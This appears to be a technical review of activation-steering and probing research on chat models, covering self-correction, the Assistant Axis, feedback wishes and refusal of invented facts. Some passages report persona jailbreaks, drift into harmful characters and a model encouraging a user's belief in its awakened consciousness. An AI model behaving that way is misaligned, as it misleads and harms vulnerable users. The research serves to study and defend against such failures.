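Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, have a judge model give each reply 0, 1 or 2 points for expressing the concept ($c$), for relating to the instruction ($r$) and for fluency ($f$). They combine the points with a harmonic mean:

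$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{r} + \frac{1}{f}}$$

A reply with 2, 2 and 1 points on the three measures scores 1.5, and a reply with 0 on any measure scores 0. For each concept, the best steering strength is chosen on half of the test instructions and the score is reported on the other half, so that a lucky choice doesn't inflate the result.

These three scores don't measure accuracy. A steered reply could open with a greeting, stay on the subject of bats, read smoothly and still include the false claim that bats are blind. Accuracy needs its own test on questions with known answers. Side effects also need a separate test, for example of whether the greeting direction makes the model more informal or more likely to agree.

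Steering with random directions of the same length shows which effects any push of that size would cause. Suppose steering raises the greeting rate from 30% to 80% and lowers accuracy on maths questions from 70% to 55%. If random directions leave the greeting rate at 30% but lower accuracy to 56%, the increase in greetings is specific to the direction, while the lost accuracy comes mostly from disturbing the model. One random direction may be unusual by chance, so testing several is better.

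### Correcting an error in the model's own answer

Tsui used steering to study self-correction, a behaviour close to correcting the user. If a user writes that 1 + 1 is 3, a chat model will usually correct the error. When Tsui inserted the same sentence at the start of the model's own reply and let the model continue, it often ended its turn without correcting the error. Only the template marker that assigns the sentence to the user or the assistant differs between the two cases, so the model can't be missing the knowledge it needs.

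Let $P_{\text{own}}$ be the share of cases in which the model reaches the right answer after an error in its own reply, and $P_{\text{user}}$ the share after the same error from the user. Tsui calls the gap between them the self-correction blind spot:

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P_{\text{own}}}{P_{\text{user}}}$$

On trivial questions, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct recovered from 13.6% of its own errors and 79.7% of errors that came from the user. This relative drop of 83% is its blind spot. The average blind spot across 14 open models without special training in reasoning was 64.5%.

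To find out whether the model's representation of who is speaking contributes to this gap, Tsui took the activation at the last token of the error in both conditions and averaged the difference over $N$ examples:

$$\mathbf{d} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\mathbf{h}_i^{\text{own}} - \mathbf{h}_i^{\text{user}}\right)$$

Subtracting this conversational-role direction should make the model treat its own error more like a user's. Tsui computed it from school maths problems, subtracted it at layer 13 at the last token of the error, and then let the model continue. The table gives the share of correct final answers in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, for strengths $\alpha$ of −3 and −5:

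| Model and type of error | No steering | $\alpha$ = −3 | $\alpha$ = −5 | Random direction, $\alpha$ = −3 | Same error from the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, trivial questions | 0.136 | 0.486 | 0.273 | 0.000 | 0.797 |
| Llama, school maths | 0.019 | 0.258 | 0.314 | 0.019 | 0.652 |
| Llama, harder maths | 0.020 | 0.134 | 0.123 | 0.022 | 0.181 |
| Qwen, trivial questions | 0.559 | 0.633 | 0.664 | 0.598 | 0.682 |
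| Qwen, school maths | 0.190 | 0.314 | 0.608 | 0.191 | 0.895 |
| Qwen, harder maths | 0.141 | 0.205 | 0.266 | 0.145 | 0.576 |

At a strength of −3, the direction produced more corrections than a random one of equal length in every row except Qwen's trivial questions, where the blind spot was already small. Adding the direction instead of subtracting it mostly kept corrections at or below their usual rate. The direction also worked on errors that Tsui hadn't used to compute it, so it doesn't depend on the content of school maths problems.

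In the first row, Llama's score on trivial questions rose from 0.136 to 0.486 at a strength of −3, then fell to 0.273 at −5. At −5, the model occasionally printed the marker that opens an assistant's turn before correcting itself, as if its own answer had been a message from a user. The best strength also differed by task and model. Scores for school maths were still rising at −5 in both models.

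In the first row, adding a random direction lowered the score from 0.136 to 0, so an arbitrary change of that size was enough to stop Llama from correcting trivial errors. The gain from steering therefore depends on the baseline, at 0.35 compared with the unsteered model and 0.49 compared with the random direction.

Tsui does not scale the direction to length 1, so a strength of −1 moves the average activation for the model's own errors to the average for a user's errors. This had little effect in most cases, and on trivial questions Llama scored slightly lower than without steering. The large gains came from pushing two to five times as far, beyond the typical difference between the two conditions. Steering can evidently cause corrections, but the direction's normal value at this one position may account for only part of the blind spot.

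Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot more, by 89.3% on average across the 14 models. It barely moved the activation along the conversational-role direction, equivalent to steering with a strength of −0.09 in Llama and −0.01 in Qwen. A model can therefore arrive at a correction in at least two ways.

The 64.5% figure applies to errors that Tsui inserted, most of which the models would not have made. When models saw their own errors presented as a user's, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Testing the steering after correct answers would also be useful, because a model made more likely to correct itself may also change answers that were right.

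### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues looked for a direction that separates a model's usual assistant character from all the other characters it can play. They worked with three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each of 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, they combined five system prompts with 240 questions to get 1,200 replies. A judge model sorted the replies by whether the model had fully taken on the role. The researchers averaged the activations over the replies for each role, $\boldsymbol{\mu}_r$, and did the same for replies in which the model behaved normally, $\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{default}}$. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the default and the average of the $R$ roles that the models fully adopted:

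$$\mathbf{v} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\boldsymbol{\mu}_r$$

The researchers computed the axis separately at every layer. They also searched for the direction along which the roles vary most, without specifying which character was the default. In the middle layer of each model, the cosine similarity between this direction and the axis was above 0.71. Consultants, reviewers and analysts lie towards the assistant's end, and bards, ghosts and hermits lie towards the other.

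Steering away from the assistant made the models more likely to take on another identity. When Qwen was told to act as a debugger and asked its name, it normally said it was a language model made by Alibaba. With steering, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma write mystical, theatrical prose whatever the role. Steering towards the assistant made the models comply less often with jailbreaks that ask them to play a harmful character. In most cases they still discussed the subject but gave a harmless answer.

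Lu and colleagues measured the projection onto the axis over conversations in which other models played the user, with 100 conversations of up to 15 turns for each of four subjects. The projection stayed in its usual range during coding and writing help, but fell steadily when users talked about emotional problems or pressed the model about its own nature. A numerical summary of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's projection, but only about 10% of the change from the previous reply. So the projection depends mostly on what the user has just written, and a text-only baseline might track it fairly well.

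A second experiment tested whether the projection of one reply predicts whether the next will be harmful. In the first turn, a system prompt gave the model one of the 275 roles and the user asked a harmless question. In the second, the user made one of 440 harmful requests. The further the first reply lay from the assistant's end, the more often the second was harmful. The correlations were 0.39 to 0.52, so the projection explained about 15% to 27% of the variance. Replies near the assistant's end were rarely followed by harmful ones. At the other end, the rate also depended on the character. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave harmful answers more often. The projection can therefore be used to detect that a model has left its usual role, but not to identify what it will do next.

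Coding conversations may be less stable than these results suggest. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from 10 organisations in long sessions as coding agents and found substantial drift in some, mainly in how they described themselves and their tone. Some models drifted almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. Condensing the earlier conversation did not reliably reverse the drift, but a single anchor meant to restore the assistant's manner largely reversed it.

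#### Capping the projection

Constant steering towards the assistant could reduce a model's abilities, so Lu and colleagues used capping instead. They set a lower limit on the projection and raised any activation that fell below it, with $\mathbf{v}$ scaled to length 1:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \min(\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{v} - \tau,\ 0)\,\mathbf{v}$$

If the limit is 4, the formula adds 3 units to a projection of 1 and leaves a projection of 6 unchanged. The researchers had to cap several neighbouring layers at once to get a useful effect, and they did so at every token. The best settings covered layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama.

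They chose the limit from the projections of 912,000 replies, some given as the default assistant and some in other roles. Of the four limits they tried, the best was the 25th percentile, the value below which a quarter of the projections fell. It is also close to the assistant's average projection, so capping presumably adjusts many ordinary replies a little as well as correcting those that have drifted far.

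Capping reduced the rate of harmful replies to 1,100 jailbreak prompts by nearly 60% according to the paper, or roughly 50% according to Anthropic's summary of the work. Scores on tests of following instructions, general knowledge, school maths and emotional intelligence stayed about the same, and some rose slightly. Lu and colleagues used these measures to compare many combinations of layers and limits and reported the best, so the figures may be somewhat optimistic for new prompts.

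The researchers also replayed individual conversations with capping. In one, a simulated user came to believe that they were awakening Qwen's consciousness and mentioned that their family was worried. Without capping, Qwen told them, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". With capping, it answered the same messages more cautiously and did not encourage the belief. These replays illustrate the effect of capping but don't measure it, because the user's messages were fixed in advance and stayed the same when Qwen's replies changed. None of the three models was a frontier model, and none reasoned at length before answering, since the researchers had turned off Qwen's extended reasoning mode.

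### A preschooler's square root

Anthropic has published a smaller example, which it calls preliminary, from its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model normally gives the square root of 27 correctly, but when the system prompt told it to be a preschool student, it replied, "I don't know! That sounds like a big math problem for grown-ups."

The researchers traced which features contributed to this answer. Features for preschool-age children were active, although the prompt mentioned neither a child nor an age. These strengthened features for playing a child, which in turn strengthened features for saying "I don't know". A feature for hard problems also contributed. It was inactive when the model, playing the preschooler, answered a question about the square root of 25. Strengthening the feature on that question made the model more likely to refuse.

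Steering with just one of the features for a child, at every position in the prompt and with a factor of 3, changed the model's answer to an unrelated question. When asked how old it was, the model replied "I'm 5 years old!" instead of explaining that it was an AI. The example shows how a role can change what a model claims to know, but it covers only a handful of prompts.

### Prompting against steering

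Writing "greet the user" in the prompt is much easier than finding a direction for greeting, and it often works better. Wu and colleagues compared the two approaches on the 2- and 9-billion-parameter chat versions of Gemma 2, using 500 concepts for each of two layers per model. Prompting worked best, followed by fine-tuning. A difference of means did worse than either, and SAE features did worse still. The only competitive steering method was one the researchers introduced in the same paper and trained on labelled examples. Methods such as the difference of means did best at detecting whether a text contains a concept, though.

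The concepts in AxBench came from the labels of SAE features, so many of them are things like a bridge or a type of programming error. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, tested targets closer to conversational behaviour and varied how specific they were. For a personality trait, the broadest target was to express autonomy, the next was to express it by showing self-directed choices, and the narrowest was to include the word "self-authored". A judge model scored the concept, the instruction and the fluency from 0 to 4, and the researchers took the harmonic mean. Averaging their results for Gemma 2 9B over personality, sentiment and style of language gives:

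| Method | What to express | How to express it | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| Difference of means | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| Steering vector trained on examples | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |

Steering worked as well as an instruction for broad targets, but a difference of means was useless for an exact word. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern, although an instruction with three worked examples beat both kinds of steering at every level. Greeting, correcting and criticising are broad targets, so AxBench's ranking probably understates how well steering works for them.

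Better ways of choosing features and strengths have also narrowed the gap. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled examples to select and label SAE features, and scored close to a common fine-tuning method on AxBench. Heyman and Vandeputte report that setting a separate strength for each token compares favourably with prompting, both on AxBench and for steering a model's persona.

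Even where prompting wins, steering remains the better experiment for finding out what a direction does, because the prompt stays the same.

### Steering a model off the subject

A model may also recover from steering while the steering continues. McKenzie and colleagues asked five chat models to explain everyday subjects, such as how to organise a closet, while strengthening an unrelated SAE feature at every token of the reply. In one case, they asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate a probability while steering it with a feature for body positions. It began by listing standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sensible explanation.

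A judge model split each reply wherever the model explicitly started again, and scored every attempt. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered replies and improved on its first attempt in 3.8%. In the four smaller models, fewer than 1% of replies contained a successful restart. Without steering, none of 7,892 replies contained a restart. Directions computed from Wikipedia articles instead of an SAE gave a similar rate of 3.6%, so the effect is not specific to SAE features.

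Seeing off-topic words is enough to make the model restart its answer, so a restart does not show that the model detects the interference in its activations. McKenzie and colleagues took the off-topic openings and had the same model continue them without steering. It restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of these restarts improved the answer. With steering, it restarted in 2% to 3% of replies to the same questions, and about 50% of those restarts improved the answer. Steering therefore makes both the restart and the recovery less likely.

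It is harder to explain why the model stays on topic after it restarts. The researchers took 447 replies in which the model had recovered and, with the steering still active, measured how well it stayed on topic from three starting points. The continuation scored 8.7 with no text to build on, 30.4 after an on-topic passage of the same length as the model's corrected text, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. On-topic text accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest may come from the correction's wording or from something in the model's computations.

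The researchers also found 26 SAE features whose activity differed between answers that fit the question and answers that didn't. Removing all 26 lowered the restart rate from 7.4% to 5.5%, and the rate of successful recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%. Removing random features with similar activity did not lower the recovery rate. About half of the 26 were more active on answers that fit the question, so they can't all be detecting a change of subject.

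Adding an instruction to notice digressions and return to the question raised the restart rate in Llama-3.3-70B from 7.4% to 31.7%. Training Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction also made it say more often that it was starting again, but did not increase the proportion of restarts that succeeded.

When steering a conversational behaviour, a single score for the whole reply can mislead. A weak effect throughout and a strong effect followed by a recovery could get the same score, so it helps to record where in the reply the behaviour appears. The rates may not apply to conversational behaviours. The judge counted only explicit restarts and missed silent recoveries. Where feature labels were available, the researchers also excluded the more abstract features, including many about conversational style, because a model can more easily detect that it has started talking about cookery than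 that it has become too polite.

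## Directions that predict a behaviour without controlling it

A probe can predict a behaviour perfectly from a direction even when steering along that direction has no effect on the behaviour. Training fits the probe to separate two sets of activations, and many directions can do that. Steering works only if the later layers use the direction to compute the reply.

### Many directions separate the same activations

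In the invented model from the greeting example, the first and third entries of the activation are both higher on average before greetings than before other replies. Suppose the first entry records whether the user's message is friendly, and the later layers use only the third entry to produce a greeting. If neither entry varies much among greetings or among other replies, a probe that reads only the first entry always predicts correctly whether the reply will be a greeting. Adding 3 units to the first entry makes the probe predict a greeting, but the reply doesn't change because the third entry stays the same.

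A probe that reads the right entry can still give a poor steering direction, because it also cancels noise. Suppose another invented activation has two entries. The first is 1 before a greeting and −1 before other replies, plus an amount that varies with the length of the message. The second contains only that amount. Subtracting the second from the first gives exactly 1 or −1, so the best probe has the direction (0.71, −0.71). The second entry has the same average in both classes, so the difference of means gives (1, 0). Which of them steers better depends on the later layers:

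| What the later layers use | Effect of 1 unit along (0.71, −0.71) | Effect of 1 unit along (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| The first entry | 0.71 | 1 |
| The first entry minus the second | 1.41 | 1 |

The activations alone can't show which row applies, so researchers have to steer with both and compare. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, did this for a whole range of directions between the two. With $\boldsymbol{\Sigma}$ as the covariance within the classes and $\mathbf{I}$ as the identity matrix, the range is

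$$\mathbf{w}_\lambda \propto (\boldsymbol{\Sigma} + \lambda \mathbf{I})^{-1}(\boldsymbol{\mu}_+ - \boldsymbol{\mu}_-)$$

A small $\lambda$ corrects strongly for noise, and a very large one gives the difference of means. The researchers used three chat models with 8 to 12 billion parameters and two contrasts, true versus false answers and positive versus negative reviews. They measured each direction's steering effect at the strength that changed the model's next-word predictions on neutral sentences by a fixed amount, so that no direction could show a larger effect merely by disturbing the model more.

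The best probes gave a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one 96% to 98% of the time. The difference of means did so only 60% to 89% of the time, but it was often better for steering. For true answers, steering with the best probe had 21% to 64% of the effect of steering with the difference of means. For reviews, the two effects were about equal. In a check at ten depths, directions closer to the difference of means steered better in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and contrast. These effects are changes in the probabilities of given answers or words, so they may not carry over to whole replies.

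Whether a direction controls a behaviour can also depend on the layer. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) trained logistic probes on prompts with one-word answers, such as "The opposite of hot is". The probes were more than 93% accurate at every layer of Gemma 2 2B, but steering in the early layers had no effect on the answer.

Sometimes steering fails at every layer and with every method tried. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied medical questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct usually answered correctly but sometimes got wrong after long reasoning. A probe on the last token of the reply distinguished these failures from other wrong answers with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always choosing the more common class. None of the 29 steering set-ups corrected the failures. Steering with a refusal direction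 worked in the same software, so a programming error is unlikely to explain the result.

Liu concludes that the direction overlaps with what the model needs to answer questions at all. Removing it lowered the model's accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, while removing random directions made almost no difference. The probe's accuracy at the end of the prompt was 54.4%, where chance is 50%, so it could barely predict these failures before the reply began.

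### Recognition or criticism

Kwon's July 2026 study is about models offering feedback on something the user has made. In one pair of messages, one user writes, "I don't usually share what I make, but I'm proud of this one," and the other asks the model to be blunt about the flaws. Both messages end with "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." The study used 60 objects, with both kinds of opening for each, for a total of 120 messages.

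The probe read Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's activation at the last prompt position. Kwon held out one of the eight pairs of phrasings at a time and tested the probe on it. Accuracy was 74% at layer 6, 94% at layer 18 and 100% at layer 24 of 36. A baseline that used only word frequencies in the text scored 48%, about as good as guessing, because the words in one phrasing don't help classify another.

The gap between 100% and 48% shows that the model represents what the user wants in a form that doesn't depend on particular words. Kwon also tested whether the probe was detecting requests, since only the messages asking for criticism contained one. When both kinds of message included a request, such as "please just celebrate this with me", the probe's best scores in four models were 96% to 100%, compared with 69% for the word-based baseline.

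The labels in this experiment describe the user's wish, not the model's reply. Kwon counts a reply as honouring a wish for recognition if it doesn't offer feedback. By that measure, Qwen-3B honoured the wish in only 65% of the messages that called for recognition. The probe classified all of these messages correctly, so its classifications can't be used to predict which of them would get unwanted feedback. The wish did affect the replies, since both Qwen-3B and Qwen-7B offered feedback about four times in five when the user asked for criticism.

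Steering towards recognition raised the rate for Qwen-3B from 65% to 82% at half strength and 98% at full strength. At full strength, the added vector was as long as the layer's average activation. If the two are at right angles, adding the vector turns the activation by 45 degrees and makes it 41% longer. The turn in OpenAI's experiment with the assistant persona feature was much smaller, at 22 degrees. At one and a half times full strength, Qwen-3B's replies became incoherent.

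An explicit instruction in the prompt produced a rate of 93%, which is statistically indistinguishable from the rate with steering. Telling the model to consider what the person was looking for lowered the rate to 45%.

Kwon scored the replies using a list of phrases that offer feedback. Three people, including Kwon, also labelled 60 replies without knowing which were steered, and the list-based scores matched the majority label for 88% of them.

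### Layer 24 and layer 30

Kwon first tried steering with the difference of means at layer 24, where the probe was perfect. Contrary to expectation, steering towards criticism didn't produce more feedback than steering towards recognition, and strengthening the recognition side tended to make unwanted feedback more common. Kwon attributes this to the model already being inclined to offer feedback on many of the messages that called for recognition. The average activation for those messages would then reflect that inclination as well as the user's wish.

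The successful attempt changed two things at once. It used the weights of a logistic probe instead of the difference of means, and it steered at layer 30. Kwon says the experiment doesn't isolate which change mattered and describes the other two combinations as untested. However, a later comparison of layers seems to cover one of them, because the paper's procedure fits a logistic direction at whichever layer it steers:

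| Direction | Steering at layer 24 | Steering at layer 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | Failed the initial check | Not tested |
| Logistic weights | 67% honoured | 98% honoured |

The rate was 65% without steering, so the logistic direction had almost no effect at layer 24. The later layer was apparently necessary. It is unclear whether the logistic direction was also necessary, because a difference of means might work at layer 30 too. Sadeghi and Becker's results are a reason to try it, although they studied different contrasts.

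The wish becomes readable at an earlier layer than the one where steering starts to work, which Kwon interprets as evidence that the model represents the wish before using it. In Qwen-3B, words of acknowledgement became prominent in the logit lens at layer 28, about where steering began to work. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probe was almost perfect by layer 10, and steering clearly raised the rate from layer 14. But Kwon acknowledges that many features, including ones the model does act on, are readable at layers before steering along them has any effect.

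### Opening words, random directions and longer replies

Steering at a late layer might only make the model open with "Congratulations", with the rest of the reply following from that word. Kwon tested this in three ways:

- The steering direction was nearly at right angles to a direction that promotes such openings, with a cosine of at most 0.14 in three models.
- Steering along the opening-word direction itself didn't reproduce the effect. In Qwen-7B, though, it left only 2 of 24 replies coherent, so that comparison says little.
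- Deleting the first sentence of each reply before scoring left the effect unchanged in Qwen-7B and reduced it by almost half in Llama-8B.

The third test is the most convincing, at least for Qwen-7B. But the steering continued while the model wrote the reply, so it could have made words of praise more likely in later sentences as well. Fixing the opening and steering only at the last prompt position would rule this out.

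For the random-direction control, Kwon steered the replies to 24 messages towards criticism and then towards recognition. Qwen-3B offered feedback in 17 replies when steered towards criticism and in 3 when steered towards recognition, a difference of 14. The largest difference among 48 random directions of the same length was 13. In Qwen-7B, the learned direction produced a difference of 16, and the largest random difference was 15. In each model, the learned direction ranked first out of 49, which would happen by chance about 2% of the time. Still, some random directions did nearly as well, so a vector this long can change how often the model offers feedback even when its direction is random.

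These results come from short replies of about 40 tokens. When Kwon let Qwen-3B write 100 tokens, the difference fell from 14 to 4, well below the largest random result of 12. Of the 24 replies steered towards recognition, 17 offered feedback, compared with 3 in the shorter version. The model first acknowledged the user's work, then returned to making suggestions. The 98% figure therefore describes the start of a reply, and a user who read the whole reply would often still find unwanted advice.

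Steering towards recognition also suppressed criticism that users had asked for. Requested feedback fell from 77% to 7% in one Qwen model, from 80% to 12% in the other, and from 68% to 42% in Llama-8B. A plausible explanation is that the direction suppresses feedback in general.

Kwon rejects this explanation because the direction has a cosine of only 0.09 to 0.13 with one fitted to the presence of feedback in the replies. But nearly orthogonal directions can have the same effect. Goldman-Wetzler and Turner found more than 800 such vectors that all produced one behaviour (cited in Nadaf, 2026, *Steerable but Not Decodable*). The loss of requested criticism is better evidence than the cosine, and it supports the simpler explanation for the Qwen models.

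### Six models and a second wish

The probe reached 100% in all six models that Kwon tested, but only three of them often ignored the wish for recognition:

| Model | Honoured without steering | Honoured with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 96% |

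In the last three, the confidence intervals with and without steering overlap. Size doesn't explain the split, since Mistral-7B and the small Phi-3.5-mini did better than Qwen-14B. Models with the same probe accuracy can therefore behave quite differently. For Qwen-3B and Llama-8B, Kwon also chose the layer and strength using half of the objects and tested them on the other half, where the rates rose from 70% to 100% and from 53% to 87%, respectively. For the other four models, Kwon chose the layer that worked best on the test messages themselves, so their steered rates may be somewhat too high.

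A second experiment comes closer to prediction without control. Kwon wrote messages whose context implied that the user wanted either support or practical help. Probes identified the implied wish with 71% to 86% accuracy in the six models, compared with 57% for the word-based baseline. Steering towards support reduced unwanted solutions, but random directions changed the replies as much or more. In Qwen-3B, the difference was 6 for the learned direction and 19 for the strongest random one. Kwon reports this as a failure to find a steering direction.

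The paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher, Kwon. It gives fairly strong evidence that a model can represent a wish without reliably acting on it, because the result holds across phrasings, objects and models. The evidence that one particular direction controls the reply is weaker, because the vectors were large, the direction only narrowly outperformed random ones, and the effect faded.

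### JSON and the capital of Norlandia

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, another preprint, published in June 2026, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues at Alomana in Italy compared a behaviour they could both detect and control with one they could detect but barely control. They mainly used the chat version of Gemma 2 2B.

The first behaviour was wrapping JSON, a text format for structured data, in the markers that set off a block of computer code. The model did this every time it was asked for an answer in JSON. The researchers took the row of the unembedding matrix for the opening brace of plain JSON, subtracted the row for the code marker, and scaled the result to length 1. Projecting an activation onto this direction showed whether the model was about to write the brace or the code marker. Adding 3.5 units of the direction in layers 20 to 25 removed the code markers from every answer,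 and the answers remained correct. None of 100 random directions had this effect.

In this report's terms, that is a token-level feature. The researchers built the direction from the two competing tokens, and near the end of the model, projecting onto it is almost the same as comparing those tokens' scores. Unsurprisingly, such a direction both predicts and controls the next token, and the result is weak evidence about behaviours that develop over many sentences.

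The second behaviour is making up answers about things that don't exist. The researchers asked 50 questions such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?" and 50 about real things. From layer 5 on, a logistic probe separated the two sets perfectly. The difference of means did too, but steering with it made the model refuse less often and invent more. One SAE feature was active on 88% of the invented names and none of the real ones, but strengthening it up to 50-fold did not change the refusals.

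To build a control direction, the researchers again used the unembedding matrix $\mathbf{W}$. They chose a set of tokens $A$ to promote and a set $B$ to suppress, then averaged the rows for each set:

$$\mathbf{d} = \frac{\bar{\mathbf{W}}_A - \bar{\mathbf{W}}_B}{\lVert\bar{\mathbf{W}}_A - \bar{\mathbf{W}}_B\rVert}$$

The refusal direction promotes "No", "cannot", "doesn't" and "I", and suppresses "The", "Yes", "is" and "It". A second direction, for detection, promotes "I", "Unfortunately", "There", "It" and "This", and suppresses "The", "In", "Paris", "Tokyo" and "1". The detection direction also separated the invented names from the real ones almost perfectly, but its cosine with the refusal direction was 0.12 (an angle of about 83 degrees). The difference of means had a cosine of −0.06 with the refusal direction.

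Galeone and colleagues found cosines from 0.12 to 0.20 in four models, and almost the same value in Gemma before and after chat training. They treat this small positive number as a stable property of language models. It may partly come from their token lists, which they kept the same for every model. Both directions promote "I" and suppress "The", while "It" is on opposite sides. If all the rows had equal length and were at right angles, these three shared tokens alone would give

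$$\cos = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\cdot\frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{5}\cdot\frac{1}{4} - \frac{1}{5}\cdot\frac{1}{4}}{\sqrt{\frac{2}{5}}\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{4}}} \approx 0.11$$

Real rows don't meet these conditions exactly, but the overlap could account for much of the 0.12.

### A rotation of 15 degrees

The researchers next combined the two directions. If $\mathbf{r}_\perp$ is the part of the refusal direction at right angles to the detection direction $\mathbf{d}$, scaled to length 1, a rotation by an angle $\theta$ gives

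$$\mathbf{d}_\theta = \cos\theta\;\mathbf{d} + \sin\theta\;\mathbf{r}_\perp$$

At 15 degrees, this is 0.97 of the detection direction plus 0.26 of $\mathbf{r}_\perp$. The researchers chose the angle on 20 invented and 20 real names, then tested it on 115 new questions with a strength of 15 units:

| Questions | No steering | Steering at 15 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| 30 with obviously invented names | 40% refused | 73% refused |
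| 30 with plausible inventions, such as a treaty | 13% refused | 60% refused |
| 55 about real things | None wrongly refused | 1 wrongly refused |

Steering clearly made the model refuse more often, with little harm to answers about real things. But the table doesn't show that the rotation helped, because the researchers didn't test the unrotated detection direction on these questions. In the smaller test used to choose the angle, the model refused 60% of the invented names without steering, 85% with the unrotated direction, and 90% with the direction rotated 15 degrees. The test had only 20 names, so the last two rates differ by one answer. At 90 degrees, which leaves only the refusal component, the rate was 80%.

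The direction the researchers chose for detection controlled refusals about as well as the one they chose for control. On a larger set of invented names, the detection direction also reduced made-up answers from about 70% to about 40%. "Failed control" accurately describes the difference of means and the SAE feature, but it is too strong for the hand-picked detection direction.

### Why the angle does not predict steerability

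Galeone and colleagues measured the cosine between the direction that detects a behaviour and the direction that controls it. If detection and control always had to share a direction, this cosine would predict whether steering would work, but the researchers rejected that use for three reasons.

Their cosine of 1 for JSON comes from using the same vector as both the detection and the control direction. When they computed a separate detection direction for JSON from activations, it was nearly at right angles to the control direction. The cosine was therefore about the same for JSON, which they could steer easily, as for invented names, which they couldn't.

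The measured angle also depends on which detection direction a researcher picks. The hand-picked direction and the difference of means both separated invented names from real ones, but the cosine between them was only 0.11.

The third reason is that the control direction for JSON was also a nearly perfect detector, while the refusal direction for invented names scored only about 0.7 as a detector, where 0.5 is chance. Only a test on activations shows this difference, and two behaviours can only suggest a general pattern. Llama-3.2-1B also had a low cosine, 0.20, yet it refused every question about an invented name without steering.

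Billa had more success with another measure, the share of prompts for which the logit lens already gives the right answer at a given layer. Across 24 pairs of concepts and five models, the highest share at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect. Part of this correlation comes from concepts that score near zero on both measures. Without them, the correlation was about 0.5 in two small models and at least 0.84 in the other three.

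The measure works less well when steering changes the task instead of promoting one answer. Nadaf computed directions for 12 tasks, such as giving a word's opposite or plural, in six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked although the logit lens didn't show the right answer at any layer. The reverse happened in only 3. Conversational behaviours such as correcting or criticising probably resemble these tasks more than single answers, so a poor logit-lens reading doesn't justify skipping the steering test.

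### From symptom to next test

When a promising direction fails, researchers first need to know which step is missing. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) tests prediction, influence and control, and also whether the model's output expresses the information at all.

Reversed effects, like the one from the difference of means for invented names, are not unusual. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) describes earlier work in which some concepts were "anti-steerable", meaning their steering vectors reliably had the opposite of the intended effect.

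To check whether the model needs a direction, *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) suppresses it by setting the projection to its average value instead of to zero:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \left((\mathbf{h} - \boldsymbol{\mu})\cdot\mathbf{d}\right)\mathbf{d}$$

Here $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the average activation. This removes the differences between prompts along $\mathbf{d}$ without pushing the projection outside its usual range.

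| Symptom | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| A text-only baseline predicts the behaviour as well as the probe | The direction represents topic or wording | Use matched prompts with identical endings, and hold out whole phrasings |
| The probe identifies the user's wish but not which replies will honour it | The labels describe the prompt | Label the replies, and compare similar prompts that lead to different ones |
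| The probe is accurate, but steering does nothing | Later layers don't use the direction, or the layer is too early | Try both the difference of means and logistic weights at several layers, and check the software with a refusal direction |
| Steering has the opposite effect | The direction includes the model's usual reaction to these prompts | Check the sign, then recompute the direction from labelled replies |
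| Random directions work almost as well | The vector is long enough to disturb the model in general | Reduce the strength, test more random directions, and compare them at equal side effects |
| The effect disappears when the opening is fixed | The direction promotes an opening word | Steer only at the last prompt position, with several neutral openings |
| The effect fades in longer replies | Steering changes the first sentences, and the model then returns to its habit | Score each sentence separately, with an unsteered comparison of the same length |
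| Requested behaviour disappears along with unwanted behaviour | The direction suppresses the behaviour in general | Test prompts that ask for the behaviour, at lower strengths |
| Steering lowers accuracy on unrelated questions | The direction overlaps with information that the model needs for other tasks | Remove the direction, compare with random removals, and consider using it only as a warning |
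| Strengthening works, but suppressing does nothing | The model has another route to the behaviour, or the strengthened value is unnatural | Stay within the feature's usual range, and suppress related features together |
| Steering works in one model but not in another | The second model may already behave as intended | Measure the unsteered rate first, then choose the layer and strength again on separate prompts |
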